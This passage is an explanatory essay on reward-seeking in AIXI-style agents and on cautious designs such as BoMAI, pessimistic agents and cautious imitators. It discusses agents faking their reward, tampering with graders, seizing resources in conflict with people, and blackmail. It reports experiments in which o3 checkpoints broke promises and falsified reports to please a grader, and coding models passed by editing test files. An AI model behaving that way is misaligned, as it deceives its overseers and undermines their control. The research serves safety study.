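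$$P(\text{box})>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

This threshold is 67% if honest work earns 0.5 points per step, and 91% if it earns 0.9. The goal-seeking agent may need much less evidence, because each step of delay halves the value it places on a goal. If reaching the goal takes 10 steps and faking it takes 3, a probability of 1 in 128 is enough.

The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box because the agent can see only the output of a program it wrote when it looks through the box. That output contains no information about the inner environment, which holds most of what the agent could learn.

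Requiring proofs would not help. Ring and Orseau note that even a Gödel machine could use the box. If it measures success by the reward it receives, faked reward counts as much as earned reward in its proofs.

### Why an agent with a perfect score still has something to lose

An agent that has set its reward to 1 may still not be harmless. It has nothing left to gain, but it can lose that reward if the environment can rewrite its code. In Ring and Orseau's example, the only possible rewrite turns the agent into a "simpleton" that always receives a reward of 0. The agent can get the highest possible reward for as long as its code stays intact, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive.

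They suggest that the goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe place to use the box, which it could secure by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. The prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice, because it has to watch the world to notice threats but may fail to predict each real observation.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. It resists the delusion box, but that is a narrow test. An agent that looks for surprises is little use to someone who wants a bridge designed, and it might run experiments that nobody wants. The result also covers only an agent that already knows its environment, and Ring and Orseau argue for most of their claims informally rather than proving them.

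### The reward-intervention argument

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has found a shortcut, whereas Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent would look for one.

Suppose a machine displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has experienced fits both the hypothesis that its reward is the number on the display and the hypothesis that its reward is the number the camera sees. The two hypotheses predict different rewards only if something comes between the display and the camera, such as a piece of paper with a "1" on it.

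The engineers want the agent to act on the first hypothesis, but the second is true of the system they built, so every reward the agent ever receives will be consistent with the second. If the engineers catch it holding up the paper and make the machine show a 0, the agent learns only that being caught leads to a 0 in front of the camera. Cohen and colleagues conclude that no observation can refute the hypothesis that the reward itself is what matters.

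The argument then moves from tampering to a conflict over resources. One can divide it into seven premises, each open to challenge.

| Premise | How one could deny it |
|---|---|
| The agent plans for the most reward over a long future | It may look only a short way ahead, or training may have given it some other goal |
| It considers the hypothesis that its reward comes from the camera | Its hypotheses may be too limited, though this would also limit its abilities |
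| It does not start with an overwhelming preference for the intended hypothesis | Someone may find a prior with such a preference |
| Testing the two hypotheses costs it little | People may watch for tests and shut it down |
| Some sequence of actions would give it lasting control of its reward | It may have too few actions available |
| More resources always make that control more secure | The extra security may not be worth a conflict |
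| It would win a conflict with people | It may be too weak, or people may have equally capable help |

The third and fourth premises are more robust than they look. Suppose the intended hypothesis takes 20 bits less to state, so the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of about one in a million. The agent has 10 million steps left and earns 0.6 points per step. If the camera hypothesis is true, controlling the camera would raise this to 1 point per step, for an extra 4 million points. The expected gain is therefore about 4 points. Holding up a piece of paper for one step loses at most 1 point, so the agent should try it. It would not run this test if the difference were 40 bits or the horizon were much shorter. AIXI itself might never run it, because AIXI can stop exploring.

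Whether the premise about available actions holds depends on what people let the agent do. *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a Towards AI summary of the argument, accepts that the premise fails for a system with only restricted actions, but notes that internet access would make many complex actions possible. A program that can only choose chess moves has no obvious way to reach its scoring system, but an agent that writes and runs code on the same network might have one.

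According to an essay version of the argument published in The Decoder, the agent would want resources to protect the camera. Asteroids, cosmic rays or people might damage it, and more energy can always reduce these risks a little further. The agent would therefore compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* adds that this could leave people without the energy needed to grow food.

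But "always a little further" doesn't imply that the agent would start a fight. Suppose it has a million steps left and a 99.9% chance of keeping control of its reward. Taking everyone's energy would raise that chance to 99.99%, which is worth about 900 points. If the agent had a 1% chance of losing the fight, its expected loss would be about 10,000 points, so it should leave people alone. It should attack only if its chance of defeat is below about 0.09%. The resource premise is therefore dangerous mainly when combined with the last one, that the agent would almost certainly win. Towards AI compares fighting such an agent to playing Go against AlphaGo, but the comparison is fair only if the agent is as far ahead of people in the physical world as AlphaGo is at Go.

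The argument is strong for an ideal reward-maximiser with a long horizon and many possible actions, but it doesn't cover every agent that learns from reward. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use causal diagrams to identify when tampering would serve an agent's goal, and some designs remove that incentive. Cohen and colleagues themselves discuss several ways to avoid the problem, including short horizons and imitation, though they have reservations about each.

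### Replacing reward with a utility function

If reward causes the trouble, one response is to give the agent a different goal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Wyeth and Hutter, replaces AIXI's total reward with a utility function, which assigns a number to each complete history of actions and observations. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, and the environment no longer has to send any reward.

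The utility function has to be continuous, meaning that a long enough beginning of a history determines its utility to any desired precision. Otherwise, there may be no optimal policy, because an agent may always gain by waiting one more step, like Hutter's agent that never took its holiday. Wyeth and Hutter prove that every continuous utility function has an optimal policy.

Their agent also needs a rule for hypotheses that stop making predictions, which leave some probability unassigned, as in Solomonoff's predictor. The usual interpretation is that this missing probability is a chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter propose that it could equally represent ignorance about what comes next, and they consider an agent that assumes the worst possible continuation.

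The choice of interpretation can reverse the agent's decision. In one example, a safe action earns 1 point, while a risky action earns 2 points but has a 50% chance of ending the history before earning them. The first step has weight 1/2, and each later step has half the weight of the one before.

| Policy | If the missing probability means death | If it means ignorance, assuming the worst |
|---|---|---|
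| Always safe | 1 | 1 |
| Always risky | 2/3 | 4/3 |

Every reward in this example is either 1 or 2, so the worst continuation is a reward of 1 at every step forever. An agent that assumes this has no reason to avoid the risky action. If rewards can be 0 but never negative, the two interpretations give the same value, because the worst continuation then gives no reward, just as death does. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death. They also say that interpreting it as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst.

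A utility function over histories is not enough to stop an agent from deceiving itself. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has one but still uses the delusion box, because its utility depends only on what it observes. Histories also include actions, so a designer could assign a low utility to any history in which the agent reprograms the box. But the designer would have to know in advance which actions do that, in an environment the agent is supposed to explore.

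Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that utility should depend on the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. An agent that wants a patient to recover would then gain nothing from a fake image of a healthy patient, as long as its model still represented the patient as sick. This approach requires an accurate model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* replies that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it.

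That reply is reasonable, but accuracy is only one difficulty. AIXI's model is a weighted collection of programs, none of which has a part labelled "the patient's health". Somebody has to find the right quantity in every program that matters, including programs that describe the world in unfamiliar terms. Wyeth and Hutter's theorems show that a universal agent can pursue a goal once someone has written it down, but not how to write down what people want. An agent with a slightly wrong goal may still find energy and control useful for achieving it.

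### Does training make reward the goal?

This matters for real systems only if they resemble the ideal agent. If AIXI Labs is right that long-horizon learning agents converge towards AIXI, powerful agents will eventually satisfy the first premise of the reward-intervention argument. AIXI Labs presents this as a danger to study, and people there say they would argue against using reinforcement learning to make language models more like AIXI.

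The alignment researcher Alex Turner objects to the idea behind this claim in his essay "Reward is not the optimization target". In his view, developers use reward to change a network, and the network need not seek it. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) repeats Turner's example of a robot that has learned the rule "if the trash detector activates near the centre of view, grab the trash". Training strengthened this rule because it led to reward, but the rule doesn't mention reward, so it would give the robot no reason to press a button that sets its reward to the maximum.

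Suppose an agent is trained with rewards for grabbing trash, and after training it can also reach a button that delivers the reward directly. AIXI compares the expected reward of every plan, so it would press the button if it knew what the button did. An agent that had learned to value grabbing trash for its own sake might not. The two agents may behave identically throughout training, as long as grabbing trash is the only way to earn reward.

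Wyeth replies to Turner's objection in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*. He accepts that today's models do not receive rewards while they work, but expects this to change as companies run them on tasks that last weeks and update them along the way. A competent model could then tell from the updates how well it was doing, or developers might show it the rewards directly. It would also have been trained on a huge range of tasks that had little in common except reward.

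He considers three ways in which such a system might still stop pursuing reward. Deployment might change how rewards affect it. Once it became more capable, it might reflect on itself and stop caring about reward. Or it might have been pursuing a proxy all along, one that coincided with reward until the situation changed. He has come to take the last two less seriously. He asks why a new date would change a system's goal without also ruining its abilities. Neural networks are powerful because they generalise well, and he suspects that good generalisation would also make them pursue reward in new situations, as AIXI does.

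This argument is weaker for goals than for abilities. A system with a false belief about bridges will design bridges that fall down, and training will correct the belief. But a robot that cares about trash and a robot that cares about reward score the same whenever picking up trash earns reward, so training has nothing to correct. Wyeth's point is more convincing if training includes many cases in which pursuing a proxy doesn't earn reward, because only the robot that cares about reward will keep scoring well. He isn't sure there is a problem, but says nobody should proceed as if there were none.

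### Reward as a message

A commenter on AIXI Labs' announcement raised a second objection, that AIXI solves the wrong problem. In practice, people use rewards to tell a system what they want. AIXI's problem treats reward only as a quantity to maximise, so a perfect solution ignores what people were trying to tell it. Similarly, a student who changes the grades in the school's computer maximises them without learning anything from them about chemistry.

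The critic prefers to describe the task as an assistance game, in which an agent tries to help a person whose preferences it doesn't know and treats the person's actions as evidence of those preferences. A forged reward is worthless in this game because it contains no information about the person. People learn what others want even though they know their own observations pass through eyes and nerves. The critic also thinks companies have good reasons to keep using pretraining followed by reinforcement learning on short, separate tasks, because rewards for short tasks are easier to judge and the results are easier to predict. Companies would lengthen the tasks only if rewards still conveyed what they wanted.

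Wyeth replies that the assistance-game framing treats the person and the agent as basic parts of the problem, which works if instructions come through a dedicated terminal. But a terminal is also a physical object with no utility function of its own, so the agent has to work out that the relevant preferences belong to a person behind the terminal and not, for example, to whoever controls the keyboard. An agent in an assistance game therefore still has to separate the message from the equipment that carries it.

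The critic is right about what developers intend, and the reward-intervention argument doesn't show that they will build a system that ignores this intention. But a developer's intention doesn't determine what a network learns. If the grader (the automated process that scores a model's answers) makes mistakes, the models that score highest in training are those that fit the grader's scoring rather than the developer's intention. Researchers can measure whether models do this.

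### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model whose goal is to help and a model whose goal is a high score behave alike when the grader rewards helpful answers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety research group Apollo Research told the two apart by changing what models believe about their grader.

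The researchers trained the models further on invented articles, memos and other documents. One set of about 4,600 documents described what the grader rewards, and an equally large set described what somebody else wants, such as users or OpenAI's leadership. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so a model could not just copy that behaviour. The researchers used documents because models may recognise a prompt that states the grader's preferences as a test. In one trial, GPT-5.5 noticed that its grader and its users wanted different things, treated the contrast as a test, and chose the style that users preferred.

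The researchers trained two copies of each model with opposite beliefs. For example, one copy might learn that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones, while the other learns the reverse. The grader and the users have to disagree because a helpful model might otherwise infer that users want whatever the grader rewards. In an early trial with only one such party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a style that EU law supposedly required, reasoning that the leadership would want to follow the law.

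The measure compares how often the two copies show a feature f, such as double quotation marks:

$$\Delta=\operatorname{logit}R(\text{grader wants } f)-\operatorname{logit}R(\text{grader opposes } f)$$

R is the fraction of answers that have the feature, and logit R is the natural logarithm of R/(1 − R). In each case, the other party wants the opposite. A positive Δ means the model sides with the grader.

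Højmark and colleagues first tested this on three models they had trained, each to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The measure mostly identified the right party. The exception was the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks, perhaps because the starting model already favoured the grader.

They then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints favored the grader more strongly, whichever party it conflicted with. The increase was clear on short Python problems but mixed on some longer tasks. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, the results changed little over the run.

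In an experiment on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
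|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

By the formula above, Δ rises from about 0.7 to about 4.2. A second test, in which models could falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar pattern.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained on coding tasks. Both had learned to pass by editing the files that contained the tests. On one question of coding style in short Python problems, the average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points for the version of gpt-oss-120b that cheated and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 15 and 2 points.

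### How close this is to AIXI

The o3 results are evidence against the view that training produces only habits like the trash-grabbing rule. The late checkpoint's behaviour depended heavily on what it believed about its grader, and this was sometimes explicit in its written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has an internal representation of its grader. Suppressing this representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

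But siding with a grader is very different from maximising all future reward. Most of the tasks were short, and a model that cares only about the score for its current answer has no reason to build a fortress around a camera. We also can't tell from this measure why a model follows its grader. It might value approval for its own sake, or it might want to avoid retraining so that it can pursue something else later.

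Redwood's models come closer to reward tampering, because they changed the files that determined their reward. However, training had rewarded them for changing those files, so they could have learned to do it by trial and error. In the reward-intervention argument, an agent uses its model of the world to work out that tampering will increase its reward, and none of these experiments tested whether models do this.

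The evidence on o3 also comes from a single run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Højmark and colleagues had warned that such a result is hard to interpret, because the documents may have failed to change the model's beliefs in a way that affects its behaviour. They had to revise their documents and training method many times before the measure worked reliably. Still, the Olmo result is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning makes models seek reward.

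### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

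Suppose training reinforces successful behaviour 1,000 times, spread evenly across the kinds of task. With 10 kinds of task, each with its own useful habit, training reinforces each habit up to 100 times, but with 1,000 kinds it reinforces each habit only once. A strategy of working out what the grader wants could succeed on every task, so training could reinforce it up to 1,000 times in either case.

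*Physics of RL* explores a similar effect in a toy model. Reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at the start, as long as training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting frequency multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

This supports Wyeth's expectation that broad training pushes systems towards a general strategy, but it doesn't show that the strategy must be reward-seeking. Working out what the user wants is also useful on every task, and it scores just as well when the grader is accurate. Reward-seeking has an advantage only when the grader makes mistakes. If the grader is wrong on 1% of tasks, a system that follows the grader can score up to one percentage point higher than one that follows the user, so training will tend to favour reward-seeking.

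## Designs for a general solver that stays cautious

If broad training pushes systems towards seeking reward, one response is to design an agent that can seek reward safely. Michael Cohen, who set out the reward-intervention argument with Hutter and Osborne, has worked on several such designs. These designs constrain what the agent can gain from the outside world, how it treats doubtful plans, or how far it may depart from human behaviour. Each comes with a theorem but makes the agent less capable.

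### A reward-seeker in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards between 0 and 1. The agent plans only for the reward in the current episode, which has a fixed number of steps. The operator can press a button to leave early, but pressing it ends the episode before the door opens, and the agent receives a reward of 0 for every remaining step.

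The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave until the episode's rewards are final. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the agent earns 0.6 points per step. If the agent persuades the operator to leave after step 10 and take over a power station on its behalf, it loses the 54 points it would have earned in the remaining 90 steps. It gains nothing in return, because it doesn't plan for later episodes.

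Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, extend the work and propose a design for the room. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete ones, with a near-vacuum between the boxes. A metal cage around the outside blocks radio signals. They think a nation or a large company could afford it.

BoMAI learns partly from a human mentor, who is not the operator and who chooses every action in some episodes. The more the agent expects to learn from such an episode, the more likely it is to hand over control. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability of handing over shrinks towards zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. They expect it to do far better, because it would learn everything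 it can from its observations, but this is speculation.

### A reward can change after the episode

The sealed room makes outside plans useless, but the agent also has to believe they are useless. The operator's rewards are stored in computer memory, which somebody could alter later. The agent could model its reward as either the number the operator typed or the number the memory finally holds. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit everything the agent has seen. An agent that believed the second model might trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that would later change the stored number.

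BoMAI plans with its most probable model, so Cohen and colleagues designed a prior that favours harmless models. Each model is a Turing machine with two working tapes. It can use an unlimited tape between episodes but only a short one during an episode. Each extra cell on the short tape multiplies the model's prior weight by a constant below 1.

A model can save memory by waiting until an episode ends to update the outside world. But if the agent's actions in the model change the outside world in ways that affect the same episode's reward, the changes have to be computed during the episode. If this takes 40 more memory cells and each cell halves a model's weight, this second, dangerous kind of model starts with about a trillionth of the weight it would otherwise have.

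The proof depends on what Cohen and colleagues call the Space Requirements Assumption, that any dangerous model that predicts the agent's experience accurately enough needs more memory during an episode than the true model does. The agent's most probable model eventually becomes accurate. With a harsh enough penalty, it also eventually uses no more memory than the true model, with a probability as close to 1 as one likes. The assumption implies that a model that meets both conditions is harmless.

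The assumption is plausible but could be false. A model only has to be accurate about what follows from the actions the agent takes. It might save memory by predicting badly how the room would respond to other actions, and use that memory to represent the outside world.

The evidence for the assumption is thin. For each of ten simulated control tasks, Cohen and colleagues found the narrowest neural network among the above-median entries on a public leaderboard. Tasks with more variables tended to need wider networks. The network for a pendulum with 3 variables had 8 units in its widest layer, and the one for a walking robot with 24 variables had 400. But the network for a harder version of the walking task, with the same 24 variables, had 1,600, so width also reflects difficulty. Cohen and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. A better test would compare a small environment with a larger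 one that contains it.

### What the sealed room costs

The safety theorem covers only the long run. For the earlier period, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would learn from the mentor's episodes that opening the door ends its reward, and that it would learn this well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

A harsher memory penalty strengthens the safety theorem but weakens the guarantee about learning, because it also lowers the weight of the true model. The proven limit on how often the agent needs its mentor is inversely proportional to that weight. The penalty multiplies a model's weight by a constant for each memory cell the model needs, so if the true model needs 1,000 cells, halving the constant makes the limit about 2<sup>1000</sup> times higher.

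The agent also can't drive a car or run a laboratory from inside the room. It can only give advice, and it gains by making that advice convincing, even when it's wrong. Cohen and colleagues think people can fix this by trial and error. For example, the operators could ask in the next episode for the best argument that the last proposal will fail. They could also put two agents in the room and reward each for beating the other in a debate.

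This works for mistakes that people can survive. BoMAI has no reason to cause or prevent harm outside, and a convincing recipe for a dangerous chemical could kill people who follow it. The agent could also use blackmail, threatening damage outside unless it gets a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that an operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving, since the agent can act outside only through the operator. That is true if the operator knows which actions would carry out the threat.

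### An agent that plans for the worst

The pessimistic agent needs no sealed room. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds a chosen level β. It judges each policy by the lowest value that any of these models predicts, and follows the policy for which this lowest value is highest:

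$$\pi^{\beta}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^{\beta}}V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

Here M<sup>β</sup> is the set of models it keeps, and V is the value of policy π in model ν.

Suppose a factory's control agent can keep using an old method or switch to a new one. It assigns a probability of 95% to model A and 5% to model B, and the two models agree about everything that has happened so far. The table gives the average reward per step that each model predicts.

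| Method | Model A | Model B | Weighted average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| New | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |

AIXI would switch, because it uses the weighted average. A pessimistic agent with β at 90% would also switch, since model A's weight alone exceeds that level. With β at 99%, the agent has to keep both models, so it stays with the old method.

Now suppose model B predicts a reward of 0 for the old method too, perhaps because it implies that the factory's main pump is about to fail. Both methods then have a worst case of 0, and the agent has no reason to prefer either. Under Cohen and Hutter's rule, it then hands the decision to a human mentor. If no mentor is available, the agent does nothing. If the mentor uses the old method and earns 0.6, that result rules out model B and the agent can carry on. Cohen and Hutter prove that this kind of deadlock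 happens only finitely many times if actual rewards never fall below some positive minimum.

The agent also asks for help when the mentor might do much better than the agent's own worst case. It picks a model of the world and a model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates what the mentor would earn. If this exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent hands control to the mentor. In the example in the table, suppose the agent is sure that the mentor would use the new method and draws its margin evenly from 0 to 2. It then asks for help on about 19% of steps. Once the mentor has tried the new method and earned 1, the agent can rule out model B and use the new method itself. If the mentor never tries it, the agent may never try it either.

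### Respecting precedent

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, while its requests for help become ever rarer. Their safety theorem is about any event E that has never happened before, such as an explosion at the factory. Let μ<sub>E</sub> be a model identical to the true world until E happens, after which the reward is 0 forever, and let w(μ<sub>E</sub>) be its prior weight. The theorem's bound then comes to

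$$P(\text{agent never causes } E \text{ first})\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

Until E happens, μ<sub>E</sub> makes the same predictions as the true model, so no evidence can favor the true model over it. If β is high enough, the agent therefore keeps μ<sub>E</sub> among its models. Every plan that causes E then has a worst case of 0, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor.

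The guarantee requires only that a program within the agent's computing limits could detect E. Nobody has to describe E to the agent, or even recognise it when it happens. This is unusual, since most safety measures need a list of what to avoid.

But the guarantee requires extreme pessimism. Suppose that after long training the true model has half of the total weight, and that adding "the reward is 0 after an explosion" takes another 20 bits. Then μ<sub>E</sub> has a weight of about one in two million. To be 99% sure that the agent will not cause the first explosion, its designers would have to let it ignore no more than about five billionths of its total probability, so a β of 99% would not give any guarantee.

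For almost any new plan, an agent that keeps so many models will have some that predict a bad outcome. The model μ<sub>E</sub> closely resembles Leike and Hutter's "hell" environment, which stops AIXI from ever trying anything new if a bad prior gives it too much weight. A pessimistic agent needs to give such a model only a little weight to act on it. The theorem also applies to harmless new events, such as the discovery of a cure, as long as a program can detect them.

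A pessimistic agent can still do better than its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, a mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, although heads earns 1 and tails only 1/2. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. This is an easy case, because the mentor has already shown what both choices do. For harder tasks, Cohen and Hutter guess that people "very often" miss patterns that their own observations make 99% certain, and a 99% pessimistic agent could use those patterns.

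Cohen and Hutter also suggest that pessimism discourages reward tampering. In the reward-intervention argument, an agent tests whether its reward comes from a display or from the camera that reads it. A pessimistic agent that finds both sources plausible expects little reward from the test in the worst case, so it has no reason to run it. They call this argument informal and say that reassuring arguments need more rigour than worrying ones.

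### Why an imitator allows what people never do

For language models, developers usually use a simpler safeguard, which penalises the model during reinforcement learning for moving too far from its base model, the version that only predicts text. The penalty is the relative entropy (KL divergence) between the two. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this safeguard can fail for a capable agent when the base model is a Bayesian imitator.

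The problem starts with an asymmetry in relative entropy. Suppose people never press a certain red button, but an imitator trained on their behavior predicts a 1% chance that they will. This error adds only about 0.015 bits to its log loss per prediction, so training only weakly corrects it. An agent that always presses the button is only 6.6 bits away from the imitator, although it is infinitely far from the people.

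A Bayesian imitator has to allow such possibilities in new situations. For every program that predicts human behaviour, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until some event E, then switches to maximising reward. No data can separate the two before E happens. If the switch takes 50 extra bits, the imitator gives at least 2<sup>−50</sup> of its weight to programs that switch. Sampling from the imitator, as Ortega's agent does, would follow these programs about once in a million billion tries. But an agent that maximises reward can look for this possibility and choose it every time, while departing from the imitator by only 50 bits in total.

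Cohen and colleagues prove that some policy earns more than v, for any v below the best achievable value, while keeping the total divergence within

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)\;\le\;K(U)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big)+d\quad\text{bits}$$

K(U) is the complexity of the agent's goal, K(E) is the complexity of the new event, ξ(h) is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant. K(U) is very small for a goal like "add up the rewards". The third term can also be kept small by adjusting v so that v × ξ(h) is a simple number, such as a power of two. If ξ(h) is around 2<sup>−1,000,000</sup>, writing down that power takes roughly 20 to 30 bits, and a few more bits bring v within 1% of its best value.

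More training data barely helps. As data accumulates, the simplest events that have not yet happened become more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They illustrate this by comparing the simplest new event in the last month of your life with the simplest in your second month. Developers of self-driving cars face a similar difficulty, because new road conditions keep turning up even in enormous datasets.

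The theorem proves that such a policy exists within the budget, but not that training would find it. The policy would be welcome if the reward exactly matched what people wanted. It is alarming only if nearly maximal reward is bad, which is the conclusion of the reward-intervention argument.

### The teacher who said nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. An agent based on it played a teacher in a written conversation, and an unmodified copy played the student. The agent's reward depended on how positive another program rated the student's replies. Instead of using the usual penalty, the researchers set a fixed limit on the agent's total divergence from the base model over a conversation of 256 tokens. A limit of 10 nats (about 14 bits) lets an agent always do something that the base model would do once in 22,000 conversations. With 20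 nats, the figure is about once in 485 million.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences. After that, the base model predicted more silence, so continuing used very little of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, the agent used nearly its whole budget to move towards silence but was silent less consistently.

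GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, chose the base model's conversations over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat agent was silent about as often as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat agent was silent more often. The average divergence per token is therefore a poor guide to how much an agent's behavior changes over a long conversation, and Cohen and colleagues advise developers to monitor the total divergence.

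The experiment shows that an agent can use a small budget to push a base model into a simple pattern that then continues almost by itself. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that reward-maximising plans are simple, which the theorem requires, because silence is simple for other reasons. They also think it implausible that one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps ignoring the student, but they didn't measure this.

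A LessWrong commenter on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggested applying the penalty to summaries of a conversation as well as to its tokens. This could catch a case like the one in the experiment, because a silent teacher might look much stranger in a summary than in the individual tokens. But a Bayesian model of summaries would also make uncertain predictions about what people would do in a new situation.

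### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

The proposed remedy applies pessimism to imitation. The agent keeps several plausible models of the human demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one model gives a driver a 90% chance of braking and a 10% chance of steering away, while another gives 60% and 40%. The agent then brakes with 60% probability, steers away with 10%, and asks for help with the remaining 30%. If one model gave braking a 100% chance and the other gave steering 100%, both of the lowest figures would be 0 and the agent would always ask.

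If the true model of the demonstrator is among those the agent keeps, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. A policy within a given distance of this imitator is therefore also within that distance of the demonstrator, and it can't press the red button if the demonstrator never would. Designers can make the chance of losing the true model as small as they like by having the agent keep more models, but it will then ask for help more often.

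An earlier theorem by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda limits these requests when the imitator is used without reinforcement learning. It shows that the cubes of the probabilities of asking at each step have a finite sum over all time. For example, the probability could fall as one over the square root of the number of steps, which would mean about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. Adding reinforcement learning can lead the agent into situations where it has to ask more often.

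Cohen and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator efficiently. They also expect the restriction to limit what a superhuman system could achieve, and describe the likely result as "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

### Who would be the mentor?

All of these designs need a person to learn from, and a careless mentor would undermine them. The pessimistic agent's guarantee covers only unprecedented events, so if the mentor once causes an explosion, it no longer covers explosions. The cautious imitator can likewise do anything its demonstrator might do.

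Cohen and Hutter reply that a mentor needs less skill than a supervisor, who has to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions in time to stop it. A mentor only has to avoid carrying one out, which is easy to do by accident when the route to disaster is complicated. This reply is good when the agent asks for help in familiar conditions, but weaker if the agent's earlier actions have led to a situation no person has faced, because the mentor then has no experience to rely on. Finding enough mentors is less of a problem, since one could serve many copies of an agent as their requests become rarer.

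### Would cautious agents lose to reckless ones?

A company whose agent stops to ask for help may lose customers to one whose agent doesn't. The disadvantage could be worse in a conflict, because an unprecedented attack may need an unprecedented response. None of the theorems covers this disadvantage, because they compare each agent with its mentor, not with a rival that accepts more risk.

A member of AIXI Labs said after its launch that coordination between people now seems even more important than technical alignment. Coordination could let people pause AI development or agree to deploy only safe systems, whereas safety methods without it might give someone a weapon. AIXI Labs also thinks that moderately safe agents could help prepare the world for dangerous ones, for example by having a pessimistic agent look for software flaws under supervision. Cautious designs therefore seem most useful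 where rules require them or where the owner would bear the loss from an accident, as in a chemical plant.

### Does any of this apply to neural networks?

None of the guarantees transfers directly to neural networks. The theorems assume that the true world or the true demonstrator is on the agent's list, and that the agent calculates exact probabilities for everything on it. A neural network has no such list, and it has no obvious equivalent of the short tape in BoMAI's models, so nobody knows how to apply the memory penalty to it.

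One could train several networks separately and use the lowest probability that any of them gives to an action. But networks trained on the same data may share a mistake. If ten of them each give pressing the red button a probability of at least 1%, the lowest is still at least 1%. Cohen and colleagues think such an ensemble may be a step in the right direction, but they hesitate to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the important possibilities.

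Some features of these designs can carry over to neural networks even if the theorems do not. Developers can keep episodes short, limit the total divergence from a base model, and let an agent stop and ask. They would then have to test whether these measures make a network safer.

### What AIXI Labs plans to do

AIXI Labs draws heavily on Cohen's designs in its work on language-model agents. It hopes to bring these designs closer to corrigibility, which means that an agent accepts correction and does not interfere with the people correcting it.

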